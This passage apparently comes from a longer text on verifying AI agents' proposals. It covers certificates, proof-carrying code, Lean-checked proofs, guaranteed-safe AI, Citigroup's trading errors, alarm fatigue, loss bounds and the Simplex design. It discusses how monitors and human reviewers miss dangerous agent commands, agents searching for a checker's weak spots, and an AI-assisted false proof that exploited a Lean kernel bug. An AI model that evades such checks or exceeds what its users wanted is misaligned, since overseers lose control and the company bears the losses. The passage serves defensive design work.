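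Certifying that a plan is the cheapest possible seems harder, because the checker would have to rule out every other plan. McConnell and colleagues describe a general technique for this, linear programming duality. Suppose the company needs 8 boxes of pens and 9 reams of paper. A £4 pack contains 1 box and 3 reams, and a £3 pack contains 2 boxes and 1 ream. The agent proposes two £4 packs and three £3 packs, which supply exactly the right amounts for £17. Its certificate is a price of £1 per box and £1 per ream. At those prices, the contents of each pack are worth exactly what the pack costs, and the 8 boxes and 9 reams are worth £17, so no combination of packs can supply them for less.

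The main benefit to a company with a capable agent is that the agent gains nothing by searching for the checker's weak spots. A correct certificate checker never approves a false claim, no matter how many variants the agent tries.

The difficulty is finding a suitable certificate. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but they describe many problems for which nobody had found one. They prove that any deterministic program can produce certificates of a weak kind with little loss of speed, if someone has a formal proof that the program is correct. Their construction is artificial, and most companies don't have such a proof.

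### Proof-carrying code

A certificate can also cover a whole program. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, considered a computer that receives a program from a source it has no reason to trust. It could insist on a digital signature, but a signature only identifies the sender, and trusted senders make mistakes too. Necula's method asks for a proof instead:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. This sets out the permitted operations, the condition that must hold before each one, and what must be true when the program starts and finishes.
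2. The sender writes the program and marks each loop with an *invariant*, a statement that is true every time the program reaches that point.
3. A fixed procedure turns the program, the invariants and the policy into a logical formula called the *verification condition*. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The sender proves the formula and attaches the proof.
4. The receiver works out the formula again from the program it received, and checks that the attached proof really proves it.
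5. If the proof is valid, the receiver can run the program as often as it likes without further checks for this property.

The payment loop in the nightly invoice program might look like this, with a policy that the program never pays out more than £25,000 in a night:

```
T := 0
FOR each unpaid invoice, with amount a
    [invariant: T is tonight's total, and T ≤ 25,000]
    IF 0 < a ≤ 10,000 and T + a ≤ 25,000
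        pay a
        T := T + a
```

The verification condition requires the invariant to hold at the start and to survive each pass through the loop. For the limit, this means that

0 ≤ 25,000, and

if *T* ≤ 25,000 and *T* + *a* ≤ 25,000, then *T* + *a* ≤ 25,000.

Both are obviously true, so the total stays within the limit however many invoices there are. Now suppose the agent had tested *T* ≤ 25,000 instead of *T* + *a* ≤ 25,000. With £20,000 already paid, the program would accept a £9,000 invoice and bring the total to £29,000. The condition for the loop is false, so the agent can't prove it, and the checker rejects the program.

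The company has to trust its own policy, the procedure that produces the formula, and the proof checker, which in Necula's system was simple enough to fit on a couple of pages. The company doesn't have to trust the agent or the tools that found the proof. If somebody tampers with the submitted program or its proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee (1996) had already tried this in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* on packet filters, small programs that choose which network messages an application receives. The core of the operating system publishes the policy and validates the proof attached to each program. A filter with a valid proof can then run inside the core without a check on each memory access, and Necula's hand-written filters were much faster than the usual kind.

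This approach is consistent with Rice's theorem because the checker doesn't have to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. It rejects every program that arrives without a valid proof, including safe programs whose senders couldn't find one. The sender can often avoid rejection by changing the program. For example, if it is hard to prove that a program never reads past the end of a list, the sender can add a test before each read, which makes the proof easy.

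In the 1990s, the main obstacle was writing the proofs. Necula doubted that his method of producing them would scale to programs of realistic size, and he hoped that compilers would generate proofs automatically.

### What certificates can establish

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives exact limits on what a checker can confirm. Call a checker efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. *NP* is the class of problems whose true claims have short certificates that an efficient, deterministic checker can confirm. If *V* is the checker and *p* is a polynomial that limits the certificate's length, then

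claim *x* is true ⇔ there is a *w*, no longer than *p*(length of *x*), such that *V* accepts (*x*, *w*).

The factorisation and the shift plan both fit this definition. Before adding randomness, *Complexity Theory* (Arora and Barak, 2007) shows that a deterministic checker cannot confirm more claims by questioning the proposer, even if it chooses each question based on earlier answers. The proposer can work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation. The checker can then read the transcript and confirm that it would have asked those questions and accepted the answers. The transcript is therefore an ordinary certificate, so the claim is already in NP.

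Some useful claims probably have no short certificate. Suppose an agent claims that no combination of 60 optional permissions would let it both create a supplier and pay it. One bad combination would refute this, but the obvious way to confirm it is to check all of the roughly 10¹⁸ combinations. In general, computer scientists don't expect short certificates to exist for claims that a set of logical conditions has no solution. *Interactive Proofs* explains that a checker can still confirm such claims by asking questions, as long as the questions are random.

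#### Checking a product with random numbers

The value of randomness is easiest to see in a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, takes about *n*³ multiplications by the ordinary method. A proposer hands over a table *C* and claims that *C* = *AB*. The checker then does the following:

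1. It makes a column *r* of *n* numbers, choosing 0 or 1 for each by a coin toss.
2. It multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and separately multiplies *C* by *r*.
3. It accepts if *A*(*Br*) = *Cr* and refuses otherwise.

A correct *C* always passes. If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* contains some number *d* that isn't zero, in row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of *Dr* is then *d* times *r*ⱼ, plus terms that don't involve *r*ⱼ. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two possible values of *r*ⱼ can make the whole entry zero. The checker therefore misses the error with a probability of at most 1/2. If it repeats the test *k* times with fresh coin tosses, the probability is at most

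2⁻ᵏ.

For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the proposer writes 51 instead of 50, the test finds the error whenever the second coin toss gives 1.

Each test needs three multiplications of a table by a column, or 3*n*² multiplications of numbers. With 10,000 rows, the ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications. Twenty tests take 6 billion and leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing an error. That bound is much stronger than an error rate measured on sample test cases, because it holds for every false *C*, including the one a hostile proposer would choose. A proposer that submits 1,000 false products has less than a 0.1% chance of getting any of them approved.

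The proposer must not learn the coin tosses before it commits to an answer. If it knew that *r* would be (1, 0), it could put the error in the second column, where the test wouldn't find it. A randomized checker may also give different answers to the same input. The company can restore most of the benefit of repeatability by logging the random numbers, so that an auditor can rerun the decision.

#### Shamir's theorem

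Random questions can also establish that conditions have no solution. Take the conditions "*x* or *y*", "not *x*" and "not *y*", with 1 for true and 0 for false. This expression equals 1 if all three hold and 0 if they don't:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)) · (1 − *x*) · (1 − *y*).

The conditions have no solution if *P* adds up to zero over all four combinations of *x* and *y*. With 60 unknowns the sum would have 2⁶⁰ terms, so the checker has the proposer do the adding and tests the answers at random points:

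1. The proposer sends a formula *g*(*x*) for *P*(*x*, 0) + *P*(*x*, 1). The right one is *x*(1 − *x*). The checker confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 0.
2. The checker picks a random value for *x*, say 3. Since *g*(3) = −6, the proposer now has to show that *P*(3, 0) + *P*(3, 1) = −6. It sends *h*(*y*) = (3 − 2*y*)(2*y* − 2) for *P*(3, *y*), and the checker confirms that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = −6.
3. The checker picks a random value for *y*, say 5, and works out *P*(3, 5) itself. It gets −56, which matches *h*(5), and accepts.

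If the conditions had a solution, the proposer would have to start with a false formula. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few values, so the checker's random choice would almost certainly force the proposer to give another false formula, and the checker would detect the error at the last step. In practice, both sides calculate with remainders after division by a large prime *q*. If there are *n* unknowns and none is raised to a power higher than *d*, the checker accepts a false claim with a probability of at most *nd*/*q* and needs only *n* rounds of questions.

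*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. Adi Shamir proved that an efficient checker that asks random questions can confirm exactly the claims in PSPACE (Barrington and Maciel 2000, *Lecture 14*). These include every claim in NP, as well as claims about contests, such as whether one side can force a win in a game of limited length. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, although most researchers think it is.

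The theorem limits only the checker's work. The proposer may need an impossible amount of time to find its answers, even if it is a more capable AI system. A company can therefore expect certificates only for claims the agent can prove, which may be far fewer than the claims a checker could confirm.

### Computer-checked mathematics

Mathematicians now routinely use small proof checkers to accept work by far more capable AI systems. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes two number theory papers that Google DeepMind posted on 2 December 2026. The papers concern class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation into primes fails in certain extensions of the whole numbers. One paper proves that, for one family of extensions, a particular part of these groups has an average size of exactly 2, as Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra's rules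 from the 1980s predicted. AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 found the proofs, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. DeepMind reports that it also checked the main theorems in Lean, the proof language that Tether and Agenra use, and it planned to add the Lean code soon after posting the papers. Lean's central program contains rules of logic and no number theory.

The Riemann hypothesis is a larger example. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this famous conjecture about the prime numbers, made with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that no readable paper came with it because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*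 (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

- The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it there.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered.

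Mathematicians could accept the result without first understanding the ideas behind it, which may take years. A company could use the same procedure for an agent's program. Whoever writes the policy should finalize the formal statement before the agent starts work, and the checker should compare the agent's theorem with that statement rather than with a version the agent supplies.

AI has also largely removed the obstacle that worried Necula. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and was about 500,000 lines long. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude worked largely on its own to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which took 11 days and was 13 million lines long.

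Even a simple checker can need a lot of memory and processing power to check a proof this long. Kevin Buzzard, who had worked on the same theorem, ran out of memory when he tried to compile Claude's proof on his own machine. As he explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A gate that has to return a decision within seconds would need to reject proofs over a set length.

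### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance: for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and any *n* of at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. But in Lean these numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

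That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement and the checker would refuse every attempt. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If a policy requires approval for every payment that is "over £25,000 and under £10,000", every program satisfies it because no such payment exists, so the agent can supply a valid proof even for a program that never asks for approval.

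People have to read the statement being proved but not the proof, and statements vary widely in length. A correct statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes only a few lines of Lean, while Claude's proof runs to millions. But the Xena post also describes a proof about finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a branch of algebra, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. A company that accepts a policy of that length may end up with a specification that is as unreadable as the program.

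The theorem may also differ from the one in the accompanying text. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 came with Lean code that the Xena post discusses. In around 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so. The written proof may also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow does not follow the written proof. The formal theorem is still proved, but Lean's acceptance of it is not evidence that the written argument is correct.

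When an agent proposes a program, the written argument is the summary it shows to a manager. Proof-carrying code handles this well because the receiver ignores the summary and derives the formula to be proved from the program that will run. The manager still has to read the policy instead of relying on the agent's description of what it proved.

The proof checker can have bugs too, and capable systems are good at finding them. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, that got past Lean's official checker in July 2026. It also got past a week-old version of an independent checker, through a different bug, so a company that relies on two checkers has to keep both up to date. Developers repaired the official checker quickly, and Lean now includes more independent checkers,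 one of which comes with a proof that it is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

### Claims about the world

A theorem depends only on definitions and logic, but most of what a company wants to know about an action also depends on other things. Whether a trade is prudent depends on future prices, and whether a message harms anyone depends on who reads it and what they do next.

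Suppose a customer has 60 unpaid invoices totalling £90,000 and sends £43,206.18 without saying which ones it is paying. The agent finds a set of invoices that adds up to exactly that amount. There are about 10¹⁸ possible sets, so finding one that matches may have been hard, but the checker only has to add up the chosen invoices. The set is a valid certificate, but it is almost no evidence of which invoices the customer meant to pay. The 60 invoices can produce at most about 9 million different totals, so on average each total belongs to more than 100 billion sets. A short note from the customer would be much better evidence, even though it isn't a proof.

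A company can often replace a vague requirement with a formal one that an agent could prove, but something always remains outside the proof:

| What the company wants | What an agent might prove | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A prudent trade | The portfolio loses at most £1 million in each of 500 price scenarios | Whether prices will resemble any of the scenarios |
| A harmless message | No text in it came from a file labelled confidential | How the recipient will use it |
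| A safe invoice program | It never pays more than £25,000 in a night | Whether the supplier delivered the goods |

The middle column can still be well worth having. The risk is that people treat it as a proof of the first column.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to bring the outside world into the proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They point out that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and argue that AI systems of comparable importance should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of capability or risk, developers would have to produce evidence that justifies high confidence in safety. The proposal has three parts:

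- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

Take an AI system that controls the pump for a 1,000-litre water tank. Each minute the pump adds *u* litres, between 0 and 50, and people draw off *d* litres, between 0 and 30 but never more than the tank holds. If *L* is the current level, the world model is

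next level = *L* + *u* − *d*.

The specification is that the level never exceeds 1,000 litres. Suppose a gate allows the pump to add *u* litres only if *u* ≤ 1,000 − *L*. The next level is then at most 1,000 − *d*, which is never more than 1,000, so a tank that starts within the limit stays within it. This one-line proof applies even if a large neural network that nobody understands chooses *u*. The developer can therefore prove something about the gate even if they can't prove much about the network.

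#### The world model and the specification

The most serious objection is that the model may be wrong. If the roof leaks and rain adds 20 litres a minute, the level can reach 1,020 litres even though the proof contains no mistake. If the company extends the model to include up to 20 litres of rain a minute, the level in a full tank can rise above the limit when nobody is drawing water, even with the pump off. No controller can then meet the specification, so the company has to install an overflow pipe or give up the guarantee.

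Supporters of the approach can reply that a model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. The tank's model allows any draw between 0 and 30 litres, and the proof covers every possibility in that range. A cautious modeller can make such ranges wide. This works well for tanks and other machinery that engineers have measured for decades, but much less well for the reactions of a million people to a political message, where the range would have to include almost anything. Almost no message could be proved safe under a model broad enough to be true.

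AI systems could help write larger models, much as they now write larger proofs. But Lean can't check whether a model matches the world, so people would have to test it against observations. If the same AI system writes the model and the plan, the same misunderstanding may appear in both.

The specification raises a separate problem, because a complete definition of "harm" would have to settle questthat people disagree about. A developer can avoid most of these questions by specifying only a few outcomes that almost everyone wants to prevent, such as an overflowing tank or a power cut. This is sensible for a machine with one job but less reassuring for a general-purpose agent, which can do damage in ways nobody listed. The SmartVault's owners would face this problem if they specified a picture of a diamond when they wanted the diamond.

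An exact specification can still omit an obvious requirement. A general-purpose AI system has rewritten zlib, a widely used file-compression program, in Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. This rules out a class of errors, but a program that didn't compress the data would satisfy the same theorem. This omission is easy to check for, because anyone can see whether the files got smaller.

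Dalrymple and colleagues also answer developers who fear that proofs will make their systems slow or uncompetitive, arguing that systems with guarantees could plausibly remain competitive with systems that have none. The sharp fall in the cost of writing proofs since 2024 supports their argument, although it doesn't reduce the cost of finding out how the world behaves.

#### Working systems in 2025 and 2026

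Of the three parts, the tools for checking proofs have advanced most, as the mathematical results show. Several of the gates for AI agents also combine a model, a specification and a check on a small scale:

| System | Model | Specification | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | What each command does to files and the network | 24 rules about where data may go | Lean proofs about the rules, and an inspection of each command's effects |
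| Solko-Breslin and colleagues' method | How tools pass on sensitive data and how often they fail | A limit on the risk of a leak | A calculated upper bound on the risk |
| ConfGuard | How an engine's remaining life changes with use | Maintenance has to match the estimated life | A tolerance based on sample engines |

The model was the weak point in all three systems. Tether's, for example, was wrong about what some commands did. These systems are useful evidence that the approach can work for files, data labels and engines, where someone can list the possible effects. They provide little evidence about whether it would work for an agent with open-ended access to people and markets.

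A company could demand proofs that the nightly invoice program never pays more than £25,000 in one night, never changes the list of approved suppliers, and never pays an invoice without a matching delivery record. An AI agent can probably supply all three, particularly if it writes the program with the proofs in mind. A delivery record may still be false, but even then the program can't exceed the £25,000 limit.

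## Overrides, alarms and limits on loss

A £25,000 nightly limit restricts the loss from a false delivery record, but only if nobody can switch it off. Companies often want to be able to override their own limits, because a checker will sometimes refuse a payment that has to go out that day. A *hard block* is a limit that the person at the screen can't override, and a *soft block* is a warning that they can dismiss. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London saw both kinds in the same window.

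### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. According to the FCA, the order screen had one box for the basket's dollar value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

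Another field normally displayed the basket's value. That morning its price feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and the field showed −58 million, which looked like the figure the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader checked only this one. A blank field would have given the trader a reason to look elsewhere.

At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, and only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which also fined the bank, counted 65 hard blocks among the 711 warnings, and the rest were soft. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down. The soft warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price it showed only that the system couldn't find the total. A second window then showed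 the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system did not accept | 7 | $7 billion |
| Later controls suspended, after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to sell | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The system sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million in 2024.

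The bank team that normally watched for such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk, which received 284 alerts about very large orders and passed none of them on. While prices fell, this desk phoned traders and read the news to find out why. A separate monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and it sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. As at Société Générale, nobody acted on the alerts in time. The trader found the mistake in a separate risk system, which showed a large and growing bet on falling prices where the trader expected a bet on rising prices.

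### The missing limit

Citigroup's hard blocks applied to each stock separately, and none applied to the basket as a whole. One stopped any order above $2 billion in a single stock, but the average order in the basket was about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. A £10,000 cap on each payment leaves the same gap if there is no limit on the day's total.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013, and in 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same rule in London would have cancelled every order. The bank added the block there 11 days after the error and cut the limit for a single stock to $250 million.

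The trading system had another control, which suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. The control suspended only eight orders that morning. A company that loosens a limit for an emergency should give the change an expiry date, as it would for an entry in a list of trusted suppliers.

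Slow selling probably saved Citigroup a lot of money. The trader had chosen a method that splits each order into small pieces and spreads them over the day in proportion to normal trading volume. Traders use this method to get a fair price, but it also slowed the sale enough that the system had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had accepted by the time the trader cancelled.

Slicing an order can also hide an error, because each piece looks small. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, therefore expects firms to apply limits to the original order as well as the pieces, and to check the running total. The briefing is non-binding guidance on rules that already require hard blocks. ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if the trader or the trading desk can override it, or if the trader can get round it by splitting the order.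 Changing a hard limit should involve the risk and compliance staff.

For soft blocks, ESMA recommends requiring the trader to take an active step to dismiss the warning, such as re-entering the order's details. If Citigroup had made its trader retype the basket's value in dollars, a program could have compared the intended $58 million with the order's $444 billion and refused to continue.

An AI agent that operates the order screen can dismiss a soft block as easily as the trader did. Overriding the block must therefore require a person to log in with credentials that the agent doesn't have.

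### When most alarms are false

Citigroup's 711 warnings came from a single mistake, and one line showing the total value would have been more useful than all of them. On an ordinary day, a company is more likely to get too many warnings about actions that are fine.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day and ten of them are bad. The checker flags all ten, but it also flags 2% of the 9,990 good ones, which is about 200. Of the 210 flags, about 95% are false, even though the checker caught every bad action. In general, if *b* is the share of actions that are bad, *c* the share of bad ones the checker flags and *f* the share of good ones it flags, the share of flags that are false is

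*f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *cb*).

Because good actions are so common, *f* matters much more than it seems to:

| Good actions flagged | False flags a day | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 95% |
| 0.4% | 40 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50% |

A reviewer who approves all 210 flagged actions without reading them is right 95% of the time and finishes early. Almost every day, the reviewer gets another reason to believe that the flags don't matter.

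Reducing false flags usually means missing more bad actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for its model-based reviewer of commands. A fast filter wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of those where Claude went beyond what the user wanted. A slower review of the flagged actions cuts false flags to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. If ten actions in 10,000 were bad, the slower review would remove about 800 false flags and let through about one more bad action. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases.

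When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach, so most false alarms lead to one retry and never reach a person. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. This also limits how long an agent can keep looking for a version that will pass. A rule-based gate could do the same, as long as it applies all its rules to each new attempt.

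### How well people review an agent's requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

Much better evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

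Real users might take more care with their own files than the testers did in a test environment, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. But even if users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half. Under the losses assumed earlier, asking a person about proposals the checker can't decide is better than refusing them only if the person catches at least about 77% of the harmful ones.

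The experiment compares people with a language model, so it doesn't show that a simple checker would do better than either. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful with its permission requests. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who didn't (43%). That gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people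 had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers reported their own habits.

Some people remove the gate altogether. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance. Most of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode sets such rules aside so its reviewer still checks the commands.

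*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105. In 80 reports the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

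These findings suggest asking people for approval less often and giving them more information when they are asked. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans before answering. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who looked at the exact code changes were less likely to approve several of the riskiest kinds of action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes that a request should show whether the action can be undone. In the payment example, the finance manager might see that a £9,000 payment would go to an account added yesterday and that the bank can't recall it.

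A company can test its own reviewers by slipping in a few harmless requests that look dangerous, as Anthropic did. If the reviewers approve most of these, the company should treat their approval as a formality and rely on limits that work without it.

### A bound on the loss

Suppose both the checker and the reviewer fail, and every action the agent takes is harmful. The loss can then be no larger than

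maximum loss per action × actions per hour × hours until somebody stops it.

If each payment is at most £10,000, the agent can make 200 an hour, and it takes six hours to notice and stop the problem, the most the company can lose is 10,000 × 200 × 6, or £12 million. This limit holds however the agent fails and however clever it is, as long as each of the three numbers is a true maximum.

| Change | Largest possible loss |
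|---|---|
| None | £12 million |
| Cap each payment at £5,000 | £6 million |
| Allow 50 payments an hour | £3 million |
| Stop the problem within one hour | £2 million |
| All three | £250,000 |

A limit on the total is stronger still. With a cap of £25,000 in any 24 hours, the agent can't lose more than £25,000 in six hours, whatever the other numbers are. The company can get a similar effect by giving the agent its own bank account and keeping only a day's spending in it. A separate account also protects the company if somebody gets round the gate, because they can take only what is in the account. But ten agents with an account each can lose ten times as much.

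#### Loss per action

Caps work well for payments because the most a company can lose on a payment is normally its amount. For other actions, the number in the request can be a poor guide to the possible loss. Citigroup lost about 3% of the value of the shares it sold, but an email that costs nothing to send can expose every customer's records. When the company can't estimate the worst-case loss, it can restrict what the action can reach. A sandbox restricts programs in this way, and it stopped most of the disguised attacks that got past Jing's gate. For data, the company can give the agent access to one customer's record at a time.

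#### Actions per hour

A rate limit will rarely get in the way if the company sets it just above the agent's normal pace, such as 50 payments an hour for an agent that usually makes 40. The limit should cover money as well as the number of actions, because an agent that normally makes 40 small payments could otherwise make 40 large ones. ESMA lists limits on messages and on repeated automatic trades among the controls that firms should have in place before an order reaches the market.

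#### Hours until somebody stops it

Detection time includes the time it takes to stop the agent. Citigroup's trader saw the problem at 09:07 but needed several attempts to cancel the orders and succeeded at 09:10:30. At the morning's average rate, the system would have sold about $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes. EU rules provide for a "kill" function that cancels a firm's orders at once. A company can block an AI agent's access at the gate, which works even if the agent is in the middle of a task or ignores an instruction to stop.

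The company can also delay the effect of an approval. If it holds each payment for *d* hours and takes *t* hours to detect and stop a problem, only the payments from the first *t* − *d* hours get out, so the bound becomes

maximum loss per action × actions per hour × max(0, *t* − *d*).

With *t* at six hours, an eight-hour hold reduces the bound to zero, provided the check can find the problem while the payments are still on hold. If the company normally learns of a wrong payment from a supplier's complaint about missing money, the hold delays the complaint too and doesn't help. Somebody has to compare the held payments with another source, such as the warehouse's delivery records. Holding only large payments, or those to new accounts, avoids making every supplier wait.

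Reconciliation shortens *t* for payments already made. A program could compare the bank's record of payments with the delivery records every hour, instead of an accountant doing it at the end of the month. The program won't recover the money, but it can suspend the agent before the next payment.

### Actions that can be undone

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports that two employees missed the error and a third caught it 90 minutes after it was posted. The bank reversed the entry some hours later and lost nothing, because the entry was between two of its own ledger accounts. In 2020 the same bank had wired about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon when it meant to pay $7.8 million in interest, and spent two years in a legal battle. The 2024 error was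 about 90,000 times as large, but the bank could correct it without anyone else's agreement. Citigroup also said that other controls would have stopped a payment of that size from leaving the bank.

A checker can therefore be less strict about actions that the company can undo by itself, but it needs to know which actions those are. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that each tool call should carry a declaration of whether somebody can reverse it or compensate for it, and that disclosing information should be treated separately.

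The declaration must not depend on the word of whoever wants the action approved. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, assigns each tool a category, from read-only to irreversible, based on what the tool can affect. A tool that can do several things gets the category of the one that is hardest to undo. Its developer may declare it harder to undo than this, but the system won't start if they declare it easier. Before a file tool overwrites anything, L3M saves the old contents so that it can restore them.

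Undoing the agent's work by restoring a saved copy can make it repeat actions that affect others outside the company. Suppose the agent pays Northgate Paper, crashes, and restarts from a copy saved before the payment. It has no memory of the payment, so it pays again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this risk and concludes that retrying is safe only with evidence that the action didn't happen, or with some way to prevent or remove duplicates. The company therefore has to keep its record of completed payments outside the copy it restores.

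Compensation is weaker than reversal. A company that pays the wrong supplier can ask for a refund, but the supplier may refuse or go bankrupt. Until the refund arrives, the checker should count the payment as a loss.

### The Simplex design

Engineers who build aircraft and other machines have a more systematic way to use a fallback. *Simplex* is a design from the 1990s that lets an unverified controller run a machine while a simple one stands ready to take over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives its parts:

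- An *advanced controller* normally runs the machine. It can be as complicated as its designers like, and nobody has to prove it safe.
- A *baseline controller* performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe.
- A *decision module*, which engineers have also verified, determines which of the two is in charge.

The decision module has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car still satisfies the rule against hitting walls, but no driver or program can prevent the crash. The design therefore uses a smaller set of *recoverable* states, *R*. If the baseline controller takes over in *R*, the machine stays in *R* and never breaks the rule. The decision module has to hand over control before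 the machine leaves *R*.

For a car, the calculation is short. At speed *v*, with brakes that slow it by *b* each second, the car needs *v*²/2*b* to stop. If the decision module checks the distance to the wall every *Δ* seconds, the car can also travel *vΔ* before the next check. The advanced controller may stay in charge only while

distance to the wall > *v*²/2*b* + *vΔ*.

A car moving at its top speed of 30 metres a second, with a braking deceleration *b* of 7.5 metres per second squared, needs 60 metres to stop. At ten checks a second it travels 3 metres between checks, so the baseline controller has to brake once the wall is 63 metres away or less. The same rule applies whether the advanced controller is a tired driver or a neural network.

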